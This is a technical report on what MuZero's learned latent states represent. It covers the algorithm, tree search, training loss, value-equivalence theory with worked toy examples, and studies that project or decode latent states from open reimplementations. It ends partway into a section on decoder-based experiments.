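# What the learned models of open MuZero agents represent, and whether the findings apply to DeepMind's MuZero

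## How MuZero works and which versions outsiders can study

MuZero is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, introduced in November 2019. It plays games by searching ahead through possible moves, as chess programs have long done, but it isn't given the rules. It uses its own play to learn a model of how the game responds to each move, and it searches inside that model. It matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that works from the actual rules, in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It also set a record at the time on the standard benchmark of 57 Atari video games.

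MuZero's learned model turns a position into an array of numbers, called a latent state, and computes further arrays from it. The model is hard to inspect because nobody designed these numbers to be readable. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether they keep matching the real game, and for how many moves. Researchers outside DeepMind have run such experiments on agents they trained themselves, usually much smaller than DeepMind's. It is harder to determine how far their findings apply to DeepMind's own agents.

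### Reinforcement learning and the three networks

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from reward. At each step, it receives an observation and picks an action, then gets a numerical reward and a new observation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents the field as a framework for making a series of decisions under uncertainty when their consequences are delayed. Board games show this delay clearly because the only reward comes with the final result. In an Atari game, the agent receives points during play.

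A policy gives each available action a probability in each situation. The value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counted slightly less.

Some agents also learn a model of their environment, so that they can predict the effects of actions without taking them. A common way to build such a model is to train a network to predict the next observation. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) points out that predicting whole images requires large, carefully designed networks, which use much of their capacity on details irrelevant to the task. MuZero's model predicts only the rewards, policies and values that its search uses.

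Three neural networks do the work, and DeepMind trains them together.

- The representation network, *h*, takes the observations so far and outputs a latent state. For Go, DeepMind gave it the last eight board positions. For Atari it gave it the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
- The dynamics network, *g*, takes a latent state and an action. It outputs the next latent state and a predicted reward.
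- The prediction network, *f*, takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value.

In symbols, with *o* for observations, *a* for actions, *r* for rewards, **p** for policies and *v* for values:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

Only *h* receives input from the real game. The dynamics network works on arrays that *h*, or *g* itself, has already produced, so it can run for any number of moves without a new observation. In Go, each latent state is a stack of 256 planes the size of the board, but no plane is designated for black stones or white ones. DeepMind's researchers wrote in 2019 that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", and that its sole purpose is to predict future policies, values and rewards accurately. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), a post for general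 readers, described a model restricted to the aspects of the environment that matter for planning.

DeepMind rescales each latent state so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1, which keeps the values bounded when *g* runs many times in a row.

### One move of a board game

Suppose that a trained MuZero agent plays crosses in tic-tac-toe. It has the centre, its opponent has a corner, and seven squares are free.

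The representation network turns the board into a latent state, which becomes the root of a search tree. From it, the prediction network computes a value and a policy prior, which assigns a probability to each of the nine squares. The program then uses the real game to check which moves are legal and excludes the two occupied squares.

MuZero then runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible move sequences and averages the values it finds there. The search runs in passes called simulations. DeepMind used 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches one that the tree does not yet contain. MuZero then calls *g* once to compute the latent state that follows that move, and *f* once to compute a policy and a value for that state. It adds the new state to the tree as a node, then carries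 the state's value back along the path to the root, updating each move's visit count, *N*, and the mean value found beyond it, *Q*.

At each node on the way down, the program takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

$$\text{score}_a = Q_a + w\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{N_a+1}, \qquad w = c_1+\ln\left(1+\frac{n+1}{c_2}\right)$$

The index *a* marks the move, *P* is the policy prior, and *n* is the total number of visits to all moves from that node. DeepMind set $c_1$ to 1.25 and $c_2$ to 19,652. With these values, the factor *w* rises only from 1.25 at the start of the search to about 1.29 after 800 visits, so a move's score depends mainly on the balance between the other parts. A move scores well if the search has found high values after it, or if the prior gives it a high probability and the search has not yet visited it much.

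In a hypothetical example of the rule, values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the root has had 24 visits, spread over three moves.

| Move | Prior *P* | Visits *N* | Mean value *Q* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.30 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.86 |

Move C has the lowest mean value but the highest score, because it has been visited only once. The next simulation therefore goes through C. If that simulation returns a value of 0.20, C's mean drops to 0.30 and its score to 0.61, and the simulation after that goes back to A. The four other squares share the remaining 0.05 of the prior, and their scores stay close to zero. A move with such a low prior can go unvisited for a long time, no matter how good it is.

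In games without fixed score limits, such as most Atari games, the program first rescales *Q* using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far.

When the simulations run out, the agent uses the visit counts to choose its move. During training it draws a move at random with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where the temperature *T* sets how strongly the draw favours the most visited move. He et al. call this the behaviour policy, to distinguish it from the policy prior, which involves no search. The behaviour policy also produces all of the agent's training data. Once the opponent has replied, the agent encodes the new board with *h* and builds a new tree.

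AlphaZero's search is much the same, except that it uses the real rules to determine the position after each move, the legal moves, and whether the game has ended. In MuZero, the networks have to supply all three. Below the root, nothing blocks an illegal move. DeepMind left out the legality checks because it found that the policy network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in the training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, such as three in a row, and DeepMind trained the networks to keep predicting the same value from there. MuZero's tree can therefore contain latent states that correspond to no possible board.

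### Training by unrolling five steps

The agent stores the games it plays. For each position, it records the observation, the move, the reward, and the search's visit distribution and value estimate. The networks train on these stored games while recent copies of the networks play new games, which are added to the store.

A training step begins with a position picked from a stored game, at time *t*. The program encodes it with *h*. It then applies *g* five times, feeding in the five moves that the players actually made next, and gets six latent states in a row. This is unrolling. From each of the six the program reads off a policy and a value with *f*, and from each application of *g* a reward, and it compares all of these with the record. The supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, the paper that Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind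 published in *Nature* in December 2020, gives the total as

$$l_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K} l^p(\pi_{t+k},\mathbf{p}_t^k)+\sum_{k=0}^{K} l^v(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+\sum_{k=1}^{K} l^r(u_{t+k},r_t^k)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

with *K* = 5. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of all three networks. The parts are as follows.

- The policy term compares the network's probabilities $\mathbf{p}_t^k$ with $\pi_{t+k}$, the share of visits that each move received when the agent searched from that position. The measure is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. (The supplement prints the formula for it without the minus sign.) Training in this way pulls the policy prior towards the result of the search.
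- The value term compares $v_t^k$ with a target $z_{t+k}$. In board games the target is the final result and the measure is the squared difference. In Atari the target is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the value ten steps on, all suitably discounted.
- The reward term compares the predicted reward with the real one, $u_{t+k}$. DeepMind drops it for board games, which have no rewards before the end.
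- The last term penalises large weights, a standard guard against overfitting.

The 2019 version of the formula starts the reward sum at *k* = 0, and the *Nature* version starts it at 1. The *Nature* version fits the design better, because *g* produces the rewards and the program has not yet applied *g* at step 0. DeepMind scales the loss by 1/*K* and halves the gradient at the start of each application of *g* to keep the later steps of the unroll from outweighing the earlier ones. One variant used reanalysis, which reruns the search on old games with newer networks to update the training targets.

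In this training step, the networks never receive the boards that followed position *t*. Those boards affect training only through the targets, because the agent searched from them when it played the game. The error at the fifth step passes back through five applications of *g* and into *h*, and it changes the weights of all three networks to improve the predicted policies, values and rewards. No term in the loss refers to the contents of a latent state, so reproducing the board exactly would not in itself lower the loss.

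### Two latent states for the same moment

Most of the evidence about what MuZero's model represents comes from comparing two latent states for the same position. In the earlier tic-tac-toe game, the agent now puts a cross on an edge, and its opponent puts a nought in another corner. The representation network can take the real board as input and produce an encoded state. Alternatively, the dynamics network can start from the latent state of two moves earlier and be applied twice, once for the cross and once for the nought. This produces an unrolled state, which is computed without using the new board.

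He and colleagues use two indices on the state *s* to distinguish encoded states from unrolled ones. The lower index is the real time step at which *h* encoded an observation, and the upper index is the number of steps taken inside the model since then. For time *t* + 2, the encoded state is $s_{t+2}^0$ and the unrolled state is $s_t^2$.

The encoded and unrolled arrays would be identical if the dynamics network tracked the game perfectly and the networks had a single code for each position. The loss requires neither condition. Every stored position can be the starting point in one training step and the second or fifth step of an unroll in another, and the loss trains the outputs of *f* towards the same targets in both cases. Two very different arrays can satisfy the loss, provided that *f* computes the same policy and value from both. Conversely, two similar arrays can yield different values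 if *f* is sensitive to the small difference between them. A gap between encoded and unrolled states is therefore a property of the model, but showing that it harms the agent's play takes further evidence.

The unrolled states are especially important because they make up most of the search tree. In a search of 800 simulations, only the root holds an encoded state. The other nodes, up to 800 of them, hold unrolled states, and the search takes its values from those nodes. Even a perfect encoder would be of limited help to the planner if the unrolled states became inaccurate after three moves.

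To make the comparison, a researcher has to run *h* and *g* separately and read the arrays they output. This requires the trained weights, which are the numbers the networks acquired in training. Game scores and lists of the moves an agent played are not enough.

### What DeepMind released

DeepMind attached Python pseudocode for the algorithm to the 2019 paper, along with the data behind the paper's plots and tables. It did the same for the *Nature* version, whose note on code refers readers to the pseudocode, public copies of the game environments, and a written description of the networks and settings. Pseudocode is also available for a later variant for games of chance. The GitHub user Mononofu (2022) posted it in *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*, a file that carries DeepMind's copyright notice.

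Two releases from Google contain runnable code. The first is a directory of Google Research code with the same title as the paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It turns the pseudocode into a working program with tic-tac-toe and Atari environments, and includes instructions for training an agent. The second is Google DeepMind's *Mctx* library, which is still current, with version 0.0.71 released in June 2026. Mctx contains fast implementations of the tree search for AlphaZero, MuZero and a later version called Gumbel MuZero. It doesn't include the learned parts, so users must supply one function for the root state and another for the dynamics.

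None of these releases includes trained weights, and DeepMind is not known to have released them elsewhere. Outsiders can read in detail how DeepMind's MuZero works and look up its scores, but they cannot check its latent states against a board. Rebuilding the agents from the pseudocode at full scale is also impractical, because DeepMind used a thousand of its TPU chips to generate games for each board game. Direct evidence about latent states has therefore had to come from other agents.

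### The open reimplementations

GitHub's *muzero* topic page listed 56 public repositories in August 2026, many of them small or long inactive. Five matter most for this report.

**muzero-general**, by Werner Duvaud, Aurèle Hainaut and Paul Lenoir, dates from December 2019, within weeks of DeepMind's paper. Its documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *MuZero General* page, describes the project as primarily educational. The project includes pretrained weights and a tool for examining the learned model. The developers tested it on a single PC with a modest graphics card. They say their agents do not always reach human level and that performance declines after a while in some environments. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the code to January 2024.

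**kaesve/muzero** implements both AlphaZero and MuZero in one TensorFlow codebase. *MuZero Vs. AlphaZero in Tensorflow* describes one aim of the project as investigating how reliable MuZero's learned models are, which makes it especially relevant to this report. Its last update was in March 2021.

**EfficientZero** is a version of MuZero modified to learn from little data. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, reported a mean score of 194.3% of human performance on a set of Atari games after only two hours of play in each. They added new terms to the training loss, so an EfficientZero agent differs from MuZero in more than size. *EfficientZero*'s documentation explains how to train and test a model but offers no trained model for download. The code last changed in December 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *EfficientZero* record.

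**MiniZero** is a C++ framework for training AlphaZero and MuZero agents. Its developers still maintain it and updated it on 18 August 2026.

**LightZero**, from the research group OpenDILab, is the broadest of the five and is also active; it was updated on 21 August 2026. It combines MuZero, EfficientZero and a series of their successors in one toolkit, so researchers can compare them under the same conditions. OpenDILab also keeps a collection of trained agents on the hosting site Hugging Face. The collection includes MuZero and EfficientZero agents, and its environments include CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and tic-tac-toe.

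Some studies also release their own material. *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, for example, has a project page with code and data. The study trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into boards or screens.

The ready-made agents are mostly for small problems. The games listed for muzero-general include CartPole, a grid world, Connect Four, Gomoku and the Atari game Breakout, but not chess or Go. In the mid-2025 documentation of *LightZero*, chess and Go were still on the waiting list for every algorithm in the toolkit.

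## Theory: what the training objective requires of the latent states

Many different models of the same game can satisfy a loss that scores only rewards, policies and values. The features these models share determine what a researcher can expect to find in a latent state, and whether a missing detail is a fault. Most of the relevant theory comes from Christopher Grimm of the University of Michigan and colleagues at DeepMind, who set out in 2020 to define when a model is good enough for planning.

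### Value equivalence

In this section *x* stands for a real state of the environment and *s* for a latent state. A model consists of a reward function and a set of transition probabilities. Together with a policy π, it defines a Bellman operator. The operator takes any function *v* over states and returns, for each state, the expected reward of one step plus the discounted *v* of the next state:

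$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(x)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\Big[r(x,a)+\gamma\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,a)\,v(x')\Big]$$

Applied again and again, the operator turns any starting function into $v_\pi$, the value function of π. Planning by value uses a model only through such operators. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed to compare models by their operators alone. A model with operators $\tilde{\mathcal T}$ is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

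$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi,\ v\in\mathcal V.$$

Each pair of a policy and a function adds equations for the model to satisfy, so enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions can only rule models out. The true model satisfies every equation, and it is the only one left when the sets include all policies and all functions.

Grimm and colleagues also worked out how fast the class shrinks as policies and functions are added. If the rewards are known, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions leave a set of transition models with dimension at most $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|-mk)$, for $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions. With ten states and four actions, the transition probabilities have 360 degrees of freedom. Four policies and five functions reduce this to at most 200, and four policies and ten functions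 reduce it to zero. With a single policy, the bound never falls below 300, however many functions are added, because one policy gives too little information about the actions it doesn't take. This limit matters for MuZero because it learns from its own play.

### Proper value equivalence

A planner doesn't need correct updates for every conceivable function. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, asked only that the model give each policy its correct value function:

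$$\mathcal M^\infty(\Pi)=\{\tilde m:\ \tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\ \text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\}$$

The superscript is the number of times the operator is applied, which goes to infinity in the derivation. This class usually contains many models even when Π includes every policy. All of them are still good enough for planning, because if a model is proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. The guarantee fails if even one deterministic policy is left out, since that policy might be the only optimal one and the model could undervalue it.

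A model in this class can get the environment's transitions wrong and still give every policy its correct value. In a grid world of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues sampled one such model, which made diagonal moves that the real grid forbids.

Both papers take the states as given and analyze which transitions between them are acceptable. MuZero also learns the states, through *h*. He et al. connect this theory to learned states by treating proper value equivalent models as abstractions of the environment. Such an abstraction may merge states if their action values agree under every policy in Π.

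### How MuZero's loss bounds the error

The 2021 paper links this theory to MuZero through a simplified loss:

$$\ell(x_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(V_{t+k}-v(s_t^k)\big)^2+\big(u_{t+k}-\tilde r(s_t^k)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $V_{t+k}$ is the sum of the next *n* discounted rewards plus the network's discounted value estimate *n* steps later. The quantity to bound is $E=\lVert v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^K v_\pi\rVert$, a root-mean-square error over the states that the behaviour policy π visits. It measures how much the true values change when the model's operator is applied *K* times. If they don't change, they are also the model's values, and the model is proper value equivalent for π.

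The proof has four steps.

1. Average the loss over the visited states. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so replacing sampled rewards and returns with their expectations can only lower the total.
2. Keep only the first and last value terms and all the reward terms. The mean loss is then at least $A^2+B^2+\sum_k R_k^2$. *A* is the gap between the value network and its own *n*-step target, *B* is the gap between model and environment in expected value *K* steps ahead, and $R_k$ is the gap in expected reward *k* steps ahead.
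3. Bound *E* from above with the same quantities. The triangle inequality splits *E* into the value network's error and the model's errors. The value network's error is at most $A/(1-\gamma^n)$, because *n* applications of the true operator shrink any error by a factor of at least $\gamma^n$. The result is $E\le aA+B+\sum_k R_k$, with $a=\gamma^K(g+\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma^n)$. The constant *g* limits how much larger the value network's worst error can be than its typical one.
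4. Square both sides and compare with step 2. With $b=a+K+2$, this gives

$$E^2\ \le\ b\,\max(a,1)\times\text{mean loss}.$$

The paper prints the constant as *ab*, which is large enough only if *a* is at least 1.

The derivation simplifies MuZero in several ways:

- It leaves out the policy term and the weight penalty.
- It uses squared errors on plain numbers. DeepMind's Atari agents predict a distribution over value ranges and train it with cross-entropy.
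- It replaces the search's value estimate in the target with the network's own.
- It assumes one fixed policy and that policy's long-run distribution of states, although MuZero trains on games from many earlier versions of itself.
- It reads the reward from the latent state alone, while *g* predicts it from a state and an action.
- It treats the moves actually played as if the policy had chosen them inside the model.
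- It needs a finite *g* and a discount below 1. DeepMind's board-game agents learn from undiscounted results, for which $1-\gamma^n$ is zero and the constant is undefined.

Even where it applies, the bound is loose. DeepMind's Atari settings were *K* = 5, *n* = 10 and a discount of 0.997. With *g* at its lowest possible value of 1, *a* is about 66 and the full constant is about 4,760. A mean loss of 0.01 then guarantees only that *E* is below about 6.9. The theorem is therefore informative when the loss is exactly zero, but much less so at the small losses that real training reaches.

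It also covers only the behaviour policy, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by adding a loss based on stored past policies. This raised the median score on the 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount in a run of 500 million frames.

### A feature that the model may leave out

Consider a world with two rooms, A and B, and a lamp that alternates between red and blue at every step. The agent can stay or move to the other room. It earns 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to go to B and stay there. Room B is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and room A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, whatever the colour of the lamp.

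A model with a single latent number is enough. The representation network outputs *s* = 0 for room A and *s* = 1 for room B. The other two networks compute the following:

| Input | Next latent state | Reward | Value of *s* | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, stay | *s* | *s* | 9 + *s* | stay if *s* = 1 |
| *s*, move | 1 − *s* | 0 | 9 + *s* | move if *s* = 0 |

Suppose the agent starts in A under a red lamp and follows the best policy. The six latent states of a training unroll are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The predicted rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the predicted values are 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10. These and the predicted policies all match their targets, so the loss is zero apart from the weight penalty. The model also correctly predicts the rewards of every other action sequence. But it represents the four real states with only two latent states, and a decoder can recover the lamp's colour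 from *s* no better than chance.

Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that if no policy's value depends on a feature, a model can give that feature arbitrary dynamics and remain proper value equivalent. For example, the model could have the lamp turn red after every step. The original 2020 definition, applied to all functions, excludes that model because the model updates some functions incorrectly. One such function is 1 under a red lamp and 0 under a blue one. When the agent stays in A under a red lamp, the true update is 0 because the lamp turns blue, but the model's update is 0.9.

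The model may merge the two lamp colours, but it doesn't have to, because a model that tracked the lamp perfectly would also reach zero loss. Bisimulation, an older criterion, allows the same freedom. It treats two states as equivalent if they give the same rewards for every action and lead to equivalent states. *DeepMDP* (2019) singles out the version that merges as many states as possible, but *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) notes that keeping every state separate also satisfies the criterion. Whether a real agent retains an irrelevant feature therefore depends on its capacity, its weight penalty and the course of its training.

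### A separate region for unrolled states

A second model of the same world uses two latent numbers, (*p*, *q*). As before, *p* gives the room, while *q* is 0 in every state that comes from *h* and 1 in every state that comes from *g*.

| Room | Encoded state | Unrolled state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 9 |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 10 |

The dynamics and prediction networks use *p* exactly as the first model used *s*, and they ignore the incoming *q*. Every reward, policy and value is still correct, and the loss is still zero. Search inside this model would give the same results as search with the real rules. But the encoded and unrolled states for the same moment are always 1 apart, the same distance as between room A and room B. If a hundred entries held the marker *q* instead of one, that distance would be 10, while the rooms would still be only 1 apart. DeepMind's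 rescaling of latent states would not prevent this, because with two extra entries fixed at 0 and 1, it would leave the states unchanged.

The gap can also cause a decoder to fail. Suppose a linear decoder computes *p* + *wq* and outputs "room B" when the result exceeds 0.5. If it is trained only on encoded states, where *q* is always 0, training never changes *w*. If *w* started at 0.8, the decoder would be perfect on encoded states but would classify every unrolled A as B. *p* still encodes the room, and a decoder trained on unrolled states would find it.

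Experiments have since found gaps between encoded and unrolled states in trained agents. Evidence from another kind of agent indicates that planning can be accurate despite large latent errors. *VPFlow* (2026) compared two training methods for agents that learn from stored data to reach goals. In successful episodes, the agents trained to predict values had much larger errors in their latent predictions than those trained to predict latent states, but smaller errors in value. Because the comparison used only successful episodes, it doesn't show how often planning is accurate when latent errors are large.

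### When two states need different latent states

The freedom to merge states has a limit. Let *x* and *y* be two real states of a deterministic environment, and suppose that taking the same sequence of actions from each produces rewards that differ by δ > 0 at some step.

Now suppose *h* assigns *x* and *y* the same latent state. The dynamics network is a fixed function, so the same actions from that latent state always produce the same predicted rewards. The model therefore makes a single prediction for two true rewards that differ by δ, and the prediction must be wrong by at least δ/2 for one of them. A model whose reward errors are below δ/2 on every action sequence must therefore assign *x* and *y* different latent states. In the two-room world, staying once gives rewards that differ by δ = 1 between A and B, but no action sequence gives rewards that depend on the lamp colour.

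The same reasoning applies to the outputs of *f*. If the search gives two positions different visit distributions, *f* can predict both exactly only if their latent states differ. The policy term therefore imposes a stricter requirement than the value theory, which omits that term. In tic-tac-toe, the search never visits an occupied square at the root, so boards with different empty squares usually need different latent states even if both are certain draws. Two drawn boards with the same single empty square can share a latent state, however the crosses and noughts are arranged.

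MuZero's loss doesn't require accuracy on every sequence, though, because training uses only moves that the agent played. *BATS* (2022) makes a related point about bisimulation, which treats two states as different if an obviously bad action is slightly worse in one of them, even though no competent agent would take that action. A trained MuZero agent could merge two such states without increasing its loss. The merge would cause errors only if the search tried the bad action inside the model.

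The proof also doesn't guarantee that the difference between latent states is easy to read. In a third model of the two-room world, *q* records the lamp, with 0 for blue and 1 for red, and *p* is 1 only in room B with a blue lamp or room A with a red one. Room A is then (0, 0) or (1, 1), and room B is (1, 0) or (0, 1). No straight line separates the two rooms, so a linear decoder gets the room right in at most three of the four states. The prediction network can still recover the room exactly as *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. A linear decoder can read the lamp perfectly, even though only the room affects reward.

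Recent theory suggests that correct values often carry more information than the lamp example implies. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a finite deterministic environment with known states, exact action values for a single policy are enough to reconstruct the environment's transitions for almost every reward function. This is because randomly chosen rewards would almost never give two states the same values. But rewards in games are far from random. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, all squares at the same distance from the goal have the same optimal value, so you can't tell from the values which of them a move leads to. Chess and Go have similarly sparse rewards.

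*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent competent at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. A MuZero agent trains towards one goal in each game, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

### Environments with chance

Go, chess and shogi involve no chance, and MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic. Applying the theory to games of chance also requires knowing whether the loss still favours a correct model when the same action can lead to different states.

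*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) calls a loss calibrated if minimising it never selects a wrong model or value function when a right one is available. It finds that MuZero's loss is calibrated for deterministic models, even in stochastic environments, but not for models that sample their next state. An earlier paper, *λ-models* (2023), had attributed the bias in MuZero's loss to stochastic environments.

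A simple example shows how the bias arises. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, so its true average value is 5. A model that samples these outcomes with the correct probabilities will sample the wrong one half the time, which gives a mean squared error of 50. A model that always predicts some other state worth 4 has errors of 4 and 6, and a mean squared error of only 26. The wrong model has the lower loss because random sampling adds to the correct model's error. A deterministic model avoids the problem if it can produce a latent state worth exactly 5, which gives the lowest possible error, 25.

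Voelcker and colleagues proved that such a deterministic model exists if the state space is connected and the functions involved are continuous. The proof covers a single step, so it doesn't guarantee that a search several moves past the coin flip will be right. The latent state worth 5 also doesn't have to correspond to either outcome. A decoder might turn it into a blend of the two, or into an unrelated position, even though its value is correct.

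A consistency loss can conflict with this solution. It pulls the unrolled state towards the average of the possible encoded states, but applying the value function to that average generally doesn't give the average value. If two equally likely outcomes have encodings 0 and 1 and the value function is $s^2$, the average value is 0.5, but the value at the average encoding is 0.25. The two always match only if the value function is linear in the latent state, up to a constant.

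In experiments on simulated humanoid robots, a corrected loss clearly improved the performance of agents with stochastic models. Voelcker and colleagues used a different architecture that shares MuZero's loss, because they knew of no reliable open-source replication of MuZero.

### What decoding can establish

If a decoder recovers a feature from encoded states, *h* has preserved that feature, but the search may not use it. A model can track the lamp, for example, without any benefit. Recovering a feature from unrolled states is more informative, because *g* never received the new observation. But a powerful decoder that had learned the rules could compute the new position itself from an unrolled state that stored only the old board and a list of moves. Success with a simple decoder is therefore better evidence that the dynamics network computed the new position.

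Decoding may fail because the decoder is too simple, as with the two rooms that no straight line could separate, or because it was trained only on encoded states. A more flexible decoder trained on unrolled states would test both explanations. If that one fails too, the feature may be missing from the latent state, and the next step is to look for an action sequence whose rewards depend on it. If none exists, the model can predict rewards and values without the feature. If one exists and the two latent states are identical, the model's reward predictions must be wrong by at least δ/2 for one of the two states, and a researcher can measure that error directly.

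*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues more generally that latent states built for forecasting and those built for decisions need different probes. A decoder that reconstructs boards or screens tests a latent state built for forecasting. MuZero's objective trains latent states for decisions, so a blurred reconstruction is weak evidence of bad planning until someone also checks the rewards and values predicted from the same latent state.

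## Projecting and decoding latent states

A researcher who has an agent's weights can plot its latent states or train a decoder to reconstruct boards and screens from them. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues at Leiden University plotted the latent states in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), using agents so small that the plots lose very little information. The kaesve/muzero code comes from this work.

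They trained agents on two standard control problems, CartPole and MountainCar. In MountainCar, the agent drives a weak car that must swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Their plots show MountainCar, where two numbers, position and velocity, fully describe the situation. The agents' latent states had either four or eight numbers. Each network had two layers with 32 hidden units, the search ran 11 simulations per move, and training in MountainCar unrolled the model for three steps. An agent took about half a day to train without a graphics card.

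### How the projection works

Four numbers are one too many to plot, so de Vries and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA). This method takes a cloud of points and finds the straight line along which they spread out most. It then finds the line at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. In symbols, it computes the covariance matrix of the latent states,

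$$C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\bar s)(s_i-\bar s)^{\top},$$

where $\bar s$ is their mean. The lines are the eigenvectors of *C*, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its line. A three-dimensional plot uses the three lines with the largest variances. If the variances were 0.10, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, for example, the plot would keep 95% of the total.

A projection of this kind can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Paths that lie apart in the plot are therefore at least as far apart in the full latent space, but paths that overlap in the plot may still differ in the direction the plot omits.

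### A warped copy of position and velocity

Before training, the encoded states all fell in nearly the same place. They spread out as the agent learned, until they filled the available space. De Vries and colleagues then encoded a full grid of positions and velocities and drew the grid's lines in the latent plot. The lines were curved, stretched in some parts and squeezed in others, but still recognisable. The agent had largely recovered the real state space, although its loss had no term for doing so.

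Colouring the plot by predicted value showed how the grid had warped. States with very different values are often neighbours in the real grid, because a car that is slightly too slow at the slope has to roll back and start another swing. These states lay far apart in the latent plot, which had low values at one end and high values at the other. De Vries and colleagues concluded that the agent groups states that the car can move between in a few steps.

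The MountainCar plots don't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that the network sorts states by value. As the paper notes, the game has one starting region and one goal, so states a few steps apart also have similar values. The plots also don't test whether MuZero drops irrelevant features, because the game has nothing like the lamp in the two-room example. Position and velocity both affect how soon the car reaches the goal, so value equivalence gives the model a reason to keep both.

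### What min-max scaling does to four numbers

Like DeepMind's MuZero, these agents rescale every latent state:

$$s_{\text{scaled}}=\frac{s-\min(s)}{\max(s)-\min(s)}$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the entries of a single array, so the smallest entry becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Some made-up outputs illustrate this.

| Raw output | Minimum | Maximum | Scaled latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
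| (2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 1.1) | −1.0 | 2.0 | (1, 0, 0.5, 0.7) |
| (4.0, −2.0, 1.0, 2.2) | −2.0 | 4.0 | (1, 0, 0.5, 0.7) |
| (0.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.25, 1, 0.625, 0) |

The first two outputs become identical because the second input is double the first. When de Vries and colleagues plotted how often each of the four numbers took each value, all four distributions peaked at 0 and 1, which they correctly attributed to the scaling. The formula rules out states such as (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), although de Vries and colleagues wrote that the model could in theory still reach any point between 0 and 1 in all four dimensions.

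Scaling leaves only two numbers free to vary in a four-number latent state, which is just enough for MountainCar's two variables. CartPole has four variables (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole), and a continuous network cannot map every combination of them to a different point on a two-dimensional surface. An agent with a four-number latent state must therefore merge some CartPole states, whatever loss it is trained with. DeepMind's MuZero avoids this problem because its latent state is much larger. With 256 planes on a 19×19 Go board, it has 92,416 numbers, so losing two hardly matters.

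### Encoded and unrolled states take separate paths

De Vries and colleagues also plotted one successful MountainCar episode twice, once using its encoded states and once using the states unrolled from the starting observation. The two paths started at the same point, but the unrolled one then ran through a completely different region of the latent space. This happened repeatedly in other experiments and reruns, with latent states of four numbers and of eight.

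Because projection cannot create distance, the gap is real. The paper doesn't measure its size, however, or count how many agents showed it.

De Vries and colleagues suspected that the gap could make planning unstable and waste the network's ability to generalise. The second worry has some basis, because *f* has to learn the values of the same situations in two separate regions. But the theory shows that a model with a marker for unrolled states has the same gap and plans perfectly. Their agents also kept solving MountainCar when they received only every tenth observation, so the unrolled states still contained the information the agents needed well beyond the three steps used in training.

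### Training agents with a decoder

A plot of paths can't show whether an unrolled state still contains the right board. To find out, Hung Guei and three colleagues at Academia Sinica in Taipei used MiniZero to train agents with decoders on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. They posted their paper, *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, in November 2024 and revised it in July 2025.

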